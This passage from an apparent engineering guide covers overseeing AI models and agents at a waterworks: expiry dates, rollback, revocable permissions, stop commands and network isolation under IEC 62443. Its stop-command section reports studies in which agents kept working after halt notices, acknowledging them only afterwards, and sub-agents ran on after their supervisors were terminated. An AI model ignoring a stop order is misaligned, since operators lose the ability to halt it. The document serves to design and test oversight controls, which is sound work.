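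Scheduled manual running would cause little disruption at the waterworks. If each of 12 operators ran the tank by hand for two hours a month, the model would be off the controls for 24 hours, or about 3% of the time. The chlorine trip would stay active and the level controller would be on standby. In some sessions, operators should have to find a fault while the model's displays are switched off. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training people to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, such as by listening to a pump or feeling its vibration. Where practising on the real process is too dangerous, operators have to use a simulator. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator was adequate for learning basic behaviour, but not for learning fast, accurate reactions.

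*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends regular unaided work, along with rotating staff between tasks and planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. The paper reports no trial of its own for these proposals. Bainbridge had warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. A utility can avoid this distrust by planting the errors in a simulator, or in recommendations that can't reach the pumps, and by telling staff that it does so.

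Planted errors also measure attention better than counting clicks. In the programming study, people who found the silent fault spent 62.2% of the time not typing, compared with 42.5% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading. But as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers can reuse the results in performance reviews. Operators who expect that have a reason to game the test, so the utility should decide who sees the scores before it plants any errors.

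## Limit models and agents that can no longer be updated or recalled

Losing the update channel does little harm on the first day, but the harm grows over months as the plant changes and the model stays the same.

### How a model goes out of date

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) describes how models lose quality as time passes since their last training, using data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and the gap between them widens over time. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* summarises another study, in which four medical models declined gradually over two and a half years, most noticeably at one year.

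None of these models ran a pump, so a waterworks can't borrow their timescales. The rate depends on how fast the subject changes. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a process guide for machine-learning projects, contrasts volatile stock-market data with the appearance of elephants, which will hardly change in the next few years. A waterworks is somewhere in between, and its staff can correct some of the changes without any update:

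| What changes | Effect | What staff can do on site |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors drift | The model receives wrong inputs | Recalibrate them |
| Pumps wear | The same command moves less water | Repair them, though a new pump may also differ from the training data |
| Seasons and customers change | Conditions leave the range of the training data | Keep the model off in unfamiliar conditions |
| The supplier finds a defect | The defect stays in the model | Switch the model off, if a warning arrives by another route |
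| A certificate expires | Software may refuse to start or connect | Install a new one by hand, if the product allows it |

Suppose the tank's level sensor drifts by 0.5% of the tank's capacity each month, and the waterworks tolerates an error of 3%. The sensor then needs recalibrating within 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 months of its last calibration. If a technician calibrated it two months before the channel failed, four months remain. After those four months, the true level could differ from the reading by 60 cubic metres.

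### Models on site and models in the cloud

When the connection to a model in a vendor's cloud breaks, the conventional controller takes over. This is in some ways safer than a local model going out of date unnoticed, but the plant loses the model during every outage. The vendor can also replace or withdraw a hosted model without anyone at the plant installing anything, so each set point should include the version number of the model that produced it. The local controller can then reject set points from versions the plant hasn't tested.

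Some vendors train a model in the cloud and install a copy on site. The copy keeps working through an outage, but it then goes out of date like any other local model.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask whether a vendor's product can run on the premises, or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. They also suggest contracts that let the operator disable AI features and require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For an on-site model with no update channel, that disclosure is the only form of recall left, so the vendor needs a named contact at the plant and a telephone number that works at night.

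### A maximum age and a shrinking range

The designer can give the model a maximum age, counted from the end of its training data rather than from installation. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* recommends comparing each update with its predecessors, which can show how quickly the older versions decay and so help to set the limit. Suppose a waterworks' demand model from last year had a forecast error of 4% when new and 10% a year later. If the error grew steadily, by half a percentage point a month, and the waterworks can tolerate 6%, the maximum age is four months.

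Age is only a rough guide, because somebody may replace a pump the day after training ends. The local controller should therefore also compare the level the model predicted with the level it measures, and end the model's control early if they diverge. But good accuracy shouldn't extend the date, because it is weak evidence against a defect that appears only in rare conditions, and the supplier may have found such a defect since the channel failed.

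The waterworks can also reduce the model's authority before the date arrives. In the handover example, the model had to give up control if the tank fell to 322.5 cubic metres or rose to 1,990. Sensor error can grow by up to 10 cubic metres each month after calibration, so both limits should move inwards by 10 cubic metres a month. After six months they are 382.5 and 1,930. Recalibrating the sensor restores the original limits. In the model's last month, the waterworks could restrict it to recommending set points, since the operators are still there to enter them.

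A model that learns on site should stop learning when its makers can no longer check the results. Otherwise it may adapt to a drifting sensor as though the readings were true. Freezing the weights makes the model go out of date, but that is easier to predict and measure than a change nobody reviewed. There may also be a legal reason to stop the learning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

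### Keep a version to go back to

A working update channel is also a hazard. On 18 November 2025, a faulty update disrupted the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot, and sends out a new file of the model's input features every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200 and caused it to crash.

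The database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors. Servers with an older version of the software had not crashed, but they gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real people.

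Cloudflare (2026) has since changed the default so that software that can't read a new file keeps the old one, which the company calls "fail stale". New configurations also reach a small part of the network first, with automatic rollback. A plant can copy this, but it also needs a test for updates that load properly but give bad outputs. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* requires a new evaluation before every deployment. At the waterworks, the new version could calculate set points for a week without applying them, while the old version keeps control.

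The stored version also has a maximum age. If the limit is four months and its training data ended three months ago, the system can run for one month after reverting to it.

Allowing rollback also lets intruders try to install an old version with a known flaw. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that a file came from the supplier unaltered. The usual defence is a minimum version number that can only rise, but if the supplier raises it with every release, the plant cannot roll back. It is better to raise the minimum only when a version turns out to be unsafe. With version 8 running, version 7 in storage and a minimum of 7, the plant can roll back. If the supplier finds a serious defect in 7, it raises the minimum to 8, and the fallback becomes the conventional controller. Once the channel is lost, the minimum stays where it is unless a technician brings a signed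 instruction to the site.

### Should a model stop working on a fixed date?

An expiry date works even on a model that nobody can reach, but there is good evidence that expiry dates themselves cause outages.

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in Ericsson software that the British mobile operator O2 used in its network, and the software failed. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers, according to the regulator Ofcom's decision, *O2 network outage* (2019). Finding a fix took about 12 hours. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported that the same fault also affected SoftBank users in Japan, London's transport timetables and some NHS trusts.

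Ofcom found that O2 had not broken any rules. Ericsson had built the certificate into the software without flagging it as a risk, and O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find that kind of problem. Ofcom now expects operators to ask suppliers how they manage certificates. A plant owner could ask the same question, and could also set a test controller's clock forward a few years to see what stops working.

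Microsoft made the opposite choice for Secure Boot, which checks that a Windows computer starts with trusted software. Its 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026. A computer without the replacements still starts and operates normally, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* describes such a computer as in a degraded security state. Eclypsium, a security company that sells tools for finding affected machines, explains that the computer can no longer receive new entries on its list of forbidden software. Its protection against newly discovered attacks therefore falls behind without any visible sign.

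Microsoft's choice is probably right for an operator's screen, since a blank screen is worse than an outdated one. Expiry works better for a model that writes set points, because the system can keep running without it. On the chosen date, the PLC stops accepting the model's values and a conventional level controller takes over. Customers still have water, and the utility pays somewhat more for electricity. This resolves much of the dispute, since people who fear a stale model and people who fear an outage can both accept that result.

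An expiry date works only if it ends the model's permission to write set points and leaves the PLC, the alarms and the chlorine trip alone. Operators should see the date on their screens months ahead and be able to hand over control earlier, on a quiet weekday morning with a full crew. The PLC must also count its own running hours, because a clock that jumps back a year would otherwise give the model an extra year.

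Expiry remains contentious where no conventional controller is good enough, as with Yokogawa's distillation column. When the model expires there, the plant has to switch to manual operation or begin a planned shutdown, so the owner will be under pressure to postpone the date. A second way to deliver updates, such as a technician with a signed file, is more useful at such a plant than a late expiry date. If the owner allows extensions, each should be short and need a named person's approval, and none should be allowed after the supplier has reported a serious defect.

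### Asking an agent to stop

A PLC can stop a set-point model by ignoring its output. Language-model agents are harder to stop because they act through other programs and can start work that continues without them.

The simplest method is to tell the agent to stop, but the evidence that this works is poor. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine server check and sent a halt notice partway through. Two OpenAI models carried on in all 40 trials. In half of those trials, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it each time, but after finishing the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials. In a later test of six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100.

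When the software around the agent ended the run as soon as the notice appeared, all 120 trials stopped. That result follows from the design, as Munirathinam points out, and it holds only for work that the software controls. Several of the models are now old, and newer ones may comply more often. But an owner who changes models every few months would have to measure compliance again each time, while enforcement by the software doesn't depend on whether the model complies.

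Operators also can't rely on what an agent writes. The agents that acknowledged the halt kept working until the end. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of trouble, but the written reasoning may omit factors that affect the action. A monitor in the control room also can't read the reasoning when the link is down. Monitoring it is useful as an extra alarm while the link works, but is a poor basis for the fallback.

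### Tasks that outlive the agent

Suppose an agent with an operator's login has scheduled a filter wash for 2 a.m., queued a flow change for 6 a.m. and delegated a pump inspection to a second agent. At 11 p.m. the operator presses stop and the first agent's process ends, but the scheduler still opens the wash valves at 2 a.m.

*A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 guest column in Water Online, states this requirement in its title. Delegation makes it harder to meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervisor, and recommends passing any interruption down to them.

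In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. None fully prevented actions during a pause or after a cancellation or timeout, although these controls imply that nothing will happen. Five of the frameworks can hold an action for a person's approval, but in all five, another action running in parallel went ahead during the wait, so a rejection could come too late to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, on tasks Khan had written to create the conditions for it. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw didn't show. Routing every action through a gate outside the framework blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each change, but the gate protects only if no action can bypass it.

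At a waterworks, the natural place for such a gate is the PLC or a small computer directly in front of it. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) number each period of authority so that the gate can check whether a task's period has ended. If the agent's tasks belong to period 7, a stop command starts period 8, and every device that can act then refuses work from period 7, whoever delivers it. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when the task was cancelled, and also when the old period was ended without telling the receiving service. The action failed when the service also refused work from the old period.

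The method returns one of three results: stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. A timeout never counts as "stopped". If the result is indeterminate, the plant should treat the agent as still running and keep the equipment under local control. The method also does not stop work that someone else authorised, which matters if the second agent was also inspecting a pump for the maintenance team.

### Permissions that lapse unless someone renews them

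If the link is down, the new number can't reach the PLC, so the agent's permission has to expire on its own. For example, the PLC might accept an agent's commands only under a permission that lasts 15 minutes, which the control room renews every five minutes while an operator is on duty. If the link fails, the agent can act for at most 15 more minutes. Such a permission works much like a heartbeat timer, but it applies to one agent and a stated set of actions.

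The process determines how long a permission may last. With a worst-case net inflow of 400 cubic metres an hour, 15 minutes of bad commands adds 100 cubic metres to the tank. An hour would add 400, which is two-thirds of the remaining space in a 2,000-cubic-metre tank that already holds 1,400.

The programmable logic controller (PLC) has to check the permission when the action happens, not when the agent requests it. A filter wash scheduled for 2 a.m. then won't run if its permission lapsed before midnight. A sub-agent should receive a narrower permission than its supervisor's, and one that ends no later. Having a script renew permissions automatically would defeat the purpose, since it would keep renewing them with nobody present.

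An agent need not be permanently retired when its permission lapses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it, with records kept in both cases. Suspension is enough after a broken link, but the owner may want to retire the agent after a leaked password or an unexplained change in behaviour.

### Actions caught halfway

A permission can lapse in the middle of an action, and the safe response depends on how far the action has gone and whether the halfway state is tolerable. These are possible choices for the waterworks:

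| State when the permission lapses | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A filter wash is under way | The PLC completes it with a fixed sequence | Stopping halfway leaves the wash valves open |
| The agent has raised an alarm limit for a test | The PLC restores the old limit | The old limit is known and still safe |
| The agent has requested a batch of chemical and received no reply | Freeze, and send someone to look | A second request could double the batch |
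| A flow change is waiting for 6 a.m. | Cancel it | Nothing has happened yet |

When oversight is lost, the agent should not finish or reverse any action itself, because it no longer has permission and may misjudge how to finish safely. A designer therefore has to write a fixed sequence beforehand for finishing or reversing each action, and the agent should not be able to start an action that lacks one.

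*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already sent. If the reply to that request never arrives, revocation blocks a retry but doesn't reveal whether the request succeeded. Restarting the agent can make matters worse. In one design Khan tested, a resumed run repeated an action it had completed before the pause.

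*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts an interruption as safe if the agent's tools hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint and resume only after confirmation. But the checkpoint can be out of date when the agent resumes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that web agents built on six strong models often kept acting on old assumptions after a user interrupted them to change the plan. If the tank held 1,400 cubic metres when the agent stopped and holds 1,000 in the morning, the agent should plan again from 1,000. An operator should approve the new plan before the PLC accepts any of it.

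## Isolate the plant without losing control: IEC 62443 practice

Plant staff sometimes have to isolate the plant's network, because that is often the surest way to stop an intruder. The IEC 62443 security standards require systems built to resist capable attackers to have this option. Isolation can also prevent control room operators from seeing what the plant is doing and the supplier from updating the model. The standards also state that security measures must not take away the functions that keep a plant safe and running.

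### Zones, security levels and essential functions

A zone is a group of equipment that needs the same protection, and a conduit is a communication channel between zones. The waterworks could have five zones: the chlorine trip, the PLC with its level controller and local screen, the model's computer, the control room, and the supplier's cloud. If the model has its own zone, staff can close its conduit to the PLC and leave everything else connected.

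The owner sets a target security level for each zone, based on the attacker it has to withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. CENELEC's draft amendment to part 4-2, the part on single components, describes level 2 attacks as using simple methods, few resources and generic skills. Level 3 attacks use sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems, and level 4 adds extended resources and high motivation. Security levels are unrelated to SILs, so a SIL 3 trip can have level 1 security. A product can also give less protection than it is capable of, as when nobody has configured a firewall capable of level 3.

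An essential function is one that a plant needs to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of its equipment. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) lists the safety function, the control function and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. Losing them means loss of protection, loss of control and loss of view, respectively. The main rule is in part 3-3, on whole systems, where IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) states that security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. Office security measures often have that potential. BIS's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the Indian edition, allows a security action to interrupt a non-essential function temporarily, and gives engineering support as an example of a function that may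 be non-essential at some sites.

So the owner has to decide whether the model is essential. At the waterworks it isn't, because the level controller can keep the tank filled at a somewhat higher electricity cost. Yokogawa's distillation column is a harder case, because conventional control had never worked on it. If its operators could no longer set the valves by hand, the model would be essential to availability, and every security measure would have to leave it running.

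### What the requirements ask for

Part 3-3 attaches each requirement to a security level, and higher levels include the lower ones. These are the requirements that matter most when oversight is lost:

| Requirement | From level | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| SR 5.2, boundary protection | 1 | Monitor and control traffic between zones |
| Deny by default | 2 | Block all traffic except what someone has listed |
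| Island mode | 3 | Cut all communication through the boundary |
| Fail close | 3 | Block all communication if the boundary device fails |
| SR 7.1, denial of service | 1 | Keep operating in a degraded mode during an attack |
| Manage communication load | 2 | Limit the effects of flooding, for example by capping traffic |
| Limit effects on others | 3 | Stop any user, including software, from flooding other systems |
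| SR 7.3, backup | 1 | Back up critical files without disturbing the plant |
| Verify backups | 2 | Check that the backup mechanism works |
| Automate backups | 3 | Make backups on a schedule |
| SR 7.4, recovery | 1 | Return to a known secure state after a failure |
| SR 7.5, emergency power | 1 | Change power supplies without weakening security or a documented degraded mode |

Fail close can cut off monitoring even without an attack. If the power supply in the waterworks' only firewall burns out, the firewall blocks all traffic and the control room can no longer monitor the tank. The plant therefore needs its fallback for a lost monitoring link even if the link itself never fails. Fail close must not disturb the safety instrumented system, which is easy to ensure if none of the trip's traffic crosses the firewall.

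During network flooding, the essential part is the conventional controller, a PLC that has to keep reading the level sensor and switching the pumps while its network port receives thousands of junk messages a second, even if the model's set points no longer get through. The rule on flooding other systems is also relevant to language-model agents, because an agent that requests years of measurements in a loop could slow the network as much as an attacker could.

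A backup of the model should include its weights, its version number, the end date of its training data and the settings of the fallback controllers. Under CENELEC's draft, components from level 2 upwards should validate a backup's integrity before restoring it. The draft also allows a restricted configuration to count as the "known secure state" if it delivers the essential functions. The waterworks could therefore recover with only the level controller and a fixed chlorine dose, and restore the model later.

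On emergency power, the model's computer should be the first thing to switch off, unless the model is essential. Suppose a battery stores 2 kilowatt-hours, and the PLC, firewall, radio and local screen draw 100 watts together. The battery can run them for 20 hours. If the model's computer draws another 400 watts, the battery lasts four hours.

The draft applies island mode and fail close to components that have more than one network interface and sit on a security boundary, again from level 3. As evidence for an evaluation, it recommends a description of how island mode works and how to activate it. CENELEC wrote the amendment to align part 4-2 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and in February 2026 it was still a draft for comment. It adds a requirement for a reset to a state the supplier defines. A reset is useful after an intrusion but can destroy evidence, as the factory resets at the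 Polish heating plant did. At level 4, the draft also calls for audit records on write-once media, which would survive a reset.

### What an island runs out of

These requirements let a plant cut itself off, but it must also be able to run afterwards. According to the notes on network segmentation in CENELEC's draft, an incident may require breaking the connections between segments. The devices then need enough local services to keep operating or to shut down in an orderly way. From level 3 up, Part 3-3 similarly requires control networks to have their network services without a connection to other networks.

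The missing services cause trouble at different times. The times here are illustrative:

| What is outside the island | When its loss matters | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Login server | At once, for anyone not logged in | An emergency account on the local screen |
| Server that assigns network addresses | Within a day, if addresses are leased for 24 hours | Fixed addresses or a second server |
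| Time server | After 10 days | A master clock inside the plant |
| Certificate authority | When the next certificate expires | A local authority |
| Model updates | At the model's maximum age | None, so the conventional controller takes over |

The loss of the time server is easy to overlook. If the PLC rejects any reading more than 10 seconds old and its clock gains a second a day on the sensor's, after 10 days it will reject even fresh readings because they look too old. Losing the login server can cause problems sooner, because the draft lets a component rely on an outside directory to identify its users. If that directory is on the business network, an operator who tries to log in after the cut may be unable to.

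CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advise owners to have a plan for bypassing or replacing the AI. Running the plant as an island is also a severe test of that plan, because nobody outside can help carry it out.

Full island mode blocks traffic in both directions, but a partial cut can preserve some oversight. A unidirectional gateway, which lets data travel only one way, would let the tank keep sending measurements to the control room while blocking anything sent back. Operators could monitor the tank but not control it, so they would need to telephone someone at the site to act for them. The gateway would also block the control room's heartbeat, so the PLC's watchdog would remove the model from control, which is the right result here.

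### An isolation in order

Suppose the waterworks finds an intruder in its business network, with no sign yet that the intruder has reached the PLC. A sensible order would be:

1. **Put a person at the local screen.** They compare the level and chlorine readings with a gauge or a hand sample, and call the control room on a telephone that doesn't use the plant's network.
2. **Take the model out of control.** The PLC stops accepting its set points, and the level controller and fixed chlorine dose take over. The control room can still see whether the handover worked.
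3. **End the agents' authority.** The control room cancels their queued tasks while it still can.
4. **Cut the supplier's remote access and cloud connection.** No essential function should depend on them, and they may lead straight to the control equipment.
5. **Cut the business network.** Staff lose reports and ordering, which can wait.
6. **Cut the link to the control room, if the intruder may be able to use it.** This comes last because it carries the operators' view.
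7. **Check the result.** The person on site confirms that the pumps respond, that alarms sound locally and that no forgotten modem is still connected.

It is better to draw the boundary with the operators inside it. If the control room and the tank are on the same island, step 6 is unnecessary and the plant loses only outside help. This is impossible when the link between them runs through a compromised network, like the one the Polish attacker used to reach the heating plant. Each station then becomes its own island and needs either a crew or a fallback that can run without one.

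An orderly cut takes time. If steps 1 to 3 take ten minutes and an intruder runs the pumps at full flow during that time at night, the tank gains about 67 cubic metres, which is tolerable because it has room for 600. But if the intruder has reached the PLC, they could also erase its program in those ten minutes, so the waterworks should cut everything at once. The handover therefore has to work without preparation. The simplest arrangement is to wire the isolation switch to the PLC, so that operating the switch also removes the model from control. Waiting for a watchdog would leave the model's last set point in force for about another 40 seconds.

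After an intrusion, the model must be removed from the control loop even if its computer is inside the island, because nobody can be sure that its weights, inputs or latest update are genuine. Before returning control to the model, staff should compare its files with an offline copy, in addition to the usual checks. In a drill, or when the owner isolates the plant because of attacks elsewhere, there is less reason to suspect the model. If operators are inside the island, the model has lost only its update channel and can run until its expiry date.

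The local screen needs to show more than the usual picture of the process:

- the level, flow and chlorine concentration, with the age of each reading
- which controller is in charge of each pump
- whether the chlorine trip is active, and whether anyone has bypassed it
- which connections are cut, and since when
- the next thing to expire, such as a certificate

All of this has to come from equipment inside the boundary. A screen that loads its pages from a head-office server will be blank while the plant is isolated, which is when the operator needs it.

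### Essential functions in the cloud

A plant that must keep its essential functions running while isolated can't host them in a cloud that isolation cuts off. The International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops the standards jointly with IEC, likewise concluded in a paper on cloud-connected control systems that implementing essential functions in the cloud does not meet ISA/IEC 62443, although the standard's concepts, such as zones and risk assessment, can be applied to cloud functions. ISA also argued that the standard's scope should extend to any cloud function that can directly or indirectly change the physical state of the equipment.

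A cloud-based model that writes the tank's flow set point would be within that scope. It would be acceptable only as a non-essential function, so the local controller must be able to work without it. A model that only forecasts demand could also be in scope if a local program automatically turns its forecast into a pump command.

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (PAS 62443-1-6, December 2025) gives owners more room for judgement. It explains how to apply the series to internet-connected industrial devices, and IEC withdraws such documents automatically after four years. In its example, a "trusted" cloud works at the supervisory and control levels. The owner lists the properties the service needs, such as availability and integrity, and verifies that the cloud and the connection to it have them. How much verification is enough depends on the owner's view of the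 risk.

The two documents are compatible if the trusted cloud runs only functions that the plant can run without. Even a supplier's cloud with 99.99% availability, which is less than an hour of outage a year, is useless while the plant is isolated, because availability figures don't include the time when the customer has disconnected.

IEC also warns that one physical device can now contain functions from several zones, and that the IT department or a contractor may run a cloud service inside the owner's building. If the model and the operator's screen are two virtual machines on one server, unplugging the server cuts off both. Staff therefore need a tested way to disconnect the model alone, and they need to know who has the password at night.

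### Software that isolates or restarts equipment by itself

An intruder may arrive when nobody is on duty, so some researchers want software to respond automatically. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to do this at KTH in Stockholm. They treated the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is how far the intruder has got, and the agent observes only counts of network packets.

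*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a software replica of a plant network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The researchers attacked it repeatedly over 14 days. Every 30 seconds, the agent received six packet counts and chose one of seven actions. It could do nothing, reset any one of the three supervisory computers, reset either tank process, or reset every computer in the supervisory and control networks at once. A reset reboots the target, renews its credentials and changes its network address, and it can briefly interrupt the process.

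The best of three agents kept 500 running guesses about the state of the network and revised them after each set of counts. The principle is easiest to see with one computer. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an intruder controls it, and that a certain burst of packets appears in 50% of intervals if so and in 5% if not. After one burst, the probability is

0.02 × 0.5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 17%

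The probability is 67% after a second burst and 95% after a third. These figures assume that the bursts are independent, but an engineer copying a large file could cause all three, and the agent would then restart a healthy computer.

In the tests, this agent beat the two that worked from raw packet counts and came close to a comparison agent that could observe the true state of the network. But its guesses relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant wouldn't have. The researchers also collected only 40,000 traffic measurements. Describing how traffic depends on the full state of the network would have taken about 100 million, or 95 years at one every 30 seconds, so they estimated only how it depends on the attacker's current action. They did not study whether the agent works on other networks or against other kinds of attack. The results are good evidence that the method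 can work on a small, known network, but not yet that it is safe on a live one. The researchers left operational safety to future work and plan a trial on an industrial testbed.

Even a low error rate would matter at a plant. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so if one in a thousand is an unnecessary reset, the plant has about three a day. An attacker who learns which traffic triggers a reset could also send it repeatedly, and if the pumps stop at each restart, the agent may keep them off. With the pumps off, the tank would be empty in 2.8 hours at peak demand.

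A responder therefore needs limits like those on the process model. At the waterworks, it could close the supplier's and business connections by itself, since that interrupts no essential function and staff can reverse it. Restarting the PLC should need an operator's approval, and so should cutting the link to the control room, because operators there could no longer correct a mistake. At level 4, Part 3-3 similarly requires two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the process. If no operator can be reached, a fixed rule in the PLC could allow one restart an hour, and only while the tank is between a third and two-thirds full. The responder should have no access to the chlorine trip.

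Pogorelec suggests the more modest use of displaying the estimated probability that an intruder controls each computer and leaving the decision to a person. This seems the better first step for most plants because it gives operators an earlier warning, and a wrong estimate doesn't stop a pump.

### Where safety and security pull apart

Safety engineers and security engineers often want opposite things from the same equipment. Security engineers prefer to lock an account after several wrong passwords, but safety engineers need a panicking operator to be able to stop a pump. Security engineers prefer to install patches quickly, but safety engineers have to reassess a trip after any change to it. A detailed error message helps both operators and intruders. If the security team finds malware, it will want to restart a controller that the safety team wants to keep running.

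Some of these conflicts have settled answers. Part 3-3 exempts operator workstations from account lockout if people need them in an emergency, and CENELEC's draft says that identification requirements must not prevent local emergency actions. An emergency stop button should not need a password, and a locked room can protect it instead.

The 2019 technical report IEC TR 63069 covers how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It keeps safety and security work separate, each with its own people and standard. Their risk assessments feed into a higher-level assessment, where the owner weighs the trade-offs. For instance, a patch for the safety trip might wait until the next planned shutdown if the security team can block the vulnerable port in the meantime.

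The two domains meet in the "security environment", an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. Inside it, a safety engineer can calculate how often the trip will fail from wear and design faults without having to guess how often someone will sabotage it, a rate for which nobody has data.

The trip's calculated probability of failure on demand of 0.01 holds only if nobody has raised its limit from 4 milligrams per litre to 40, which staff can no longer assume once an intruder gets in. Isolating the plant stops further changes from outside but doesn't undo those already made. Before staff rely on the trip during an isolation, they should compare its limit, bypass and program with an offline copy and test it with a sample of known concentration. If they can't do that soon, the safer choice is to stop the dosing pump and use the chlorinated water already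 in the tank while they check.

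## Prevent many devices from falling back at once

A solar inverter, which converts a panel's direct current into grid electricity, can safely cut its output when it loses its communications link. The effect of one inverter on the grid is too small to measure. But if 50,000 inverters do this within a few seconds, the grid loses as much supply as a small power station provides. Choosing a fallback for each device separately, as described earlier, doesn't prevent such a loss, because the owner of one inverter can't know how many others will react at the same moment.

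Devices fall back together when they share a trigger, such as a supplier's cloud service, a certificate, a model version or a disturbance they all measure. Suppose 50,000 home batteries receive a heartbeat from the same cloud service every 10 seconds, and each has a 30-second watchdog. If the service fails, every battery switches to its fallback between 20 and 30 seconds later, in a common-cause event where no battery is faulty.

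### Blue Cut, 2016: inverters that misread the grid

On the morning of 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire spread towards a group of high-voltage lines in southern California. At 11:45 it caused a short circuit between two wires of a 500-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should. Many solar plants stopped producing even though the fault had not disconnected any of them, and the grid lost 1,178 megawatts.

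NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes most of the loss to two settings. About 700 megawatts tripped because of a false frequency reading. The inverters calculated frequency almost instantly from the shape of the voltage wave, which the fault had distorted. They got a result below 57 hertz, which they were set to respond to by tripping within 10 milliseconds, but the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. About 450 megawatts more paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal, and took about two minutes to return to full output.

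The 57-hertz setting came partly from a misunderstanding. A NERC standard listed "instantaneous trip" at that frequency, meaning that a generator was allowed to disconnect, but many manufacturers believed that it was required to.

To find the cause, manufacturers played recordings of the fault back into their inverters. One manufacturer then agreed with California's grid operator that its inverters would wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. NERC recommended that inverters restore their output within five seconds if they pause during a voltage dip. It also sent the industry an alert about inverter settings, as ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* recounts.

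Changing the voltage setting was harder. At least one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current through a voltage dip, and some other manufacturers no longer existed. The problem continued after the first round of fixes. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four similar events in 2024. In the largest, the western grid lost 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power.

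### Virginia, 2024: data centres that counted to three

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Many line faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment tried three times from each end to switch the line back on. This fault was permanent, and together with the failed attempts it caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

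Data centres have batteries for voltage dips and usually return to grid power almost at once. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that some also count the dips and, typically after three in a minute, switch to their backup supply until someone switches them back by hand. In the reviewed incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid. The total loss reached about 1,500 megawatts.

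The grid then had too much generation. Frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 hertz, but voltage reached 7% above nominal and operators had to bring it down. The counter is a sensible precaution against an unreliable supply for a single data centre, but it became a problem for the grid because so many data centres in one area used similar thresholds. The line's settings also contributed. If the equipment had waited more than a minute after its first attempt, the third dip would have come too late to bring the count to three.

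NERC advised grid companies to consider this when they configure automatic reclosing, to study how much demand a fault could remove, and to agree on reconnection rates with large customers. A much larger event on 22 July 2026 showed that one group's fallback can trigger another's. According to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* on PJM Inside Lines, the regional grid operator's news site, a line failure first caused data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts to leave the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to leave as well. PJM's preliminary estimate of the total drop in demand was about 3,800 megawatts. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

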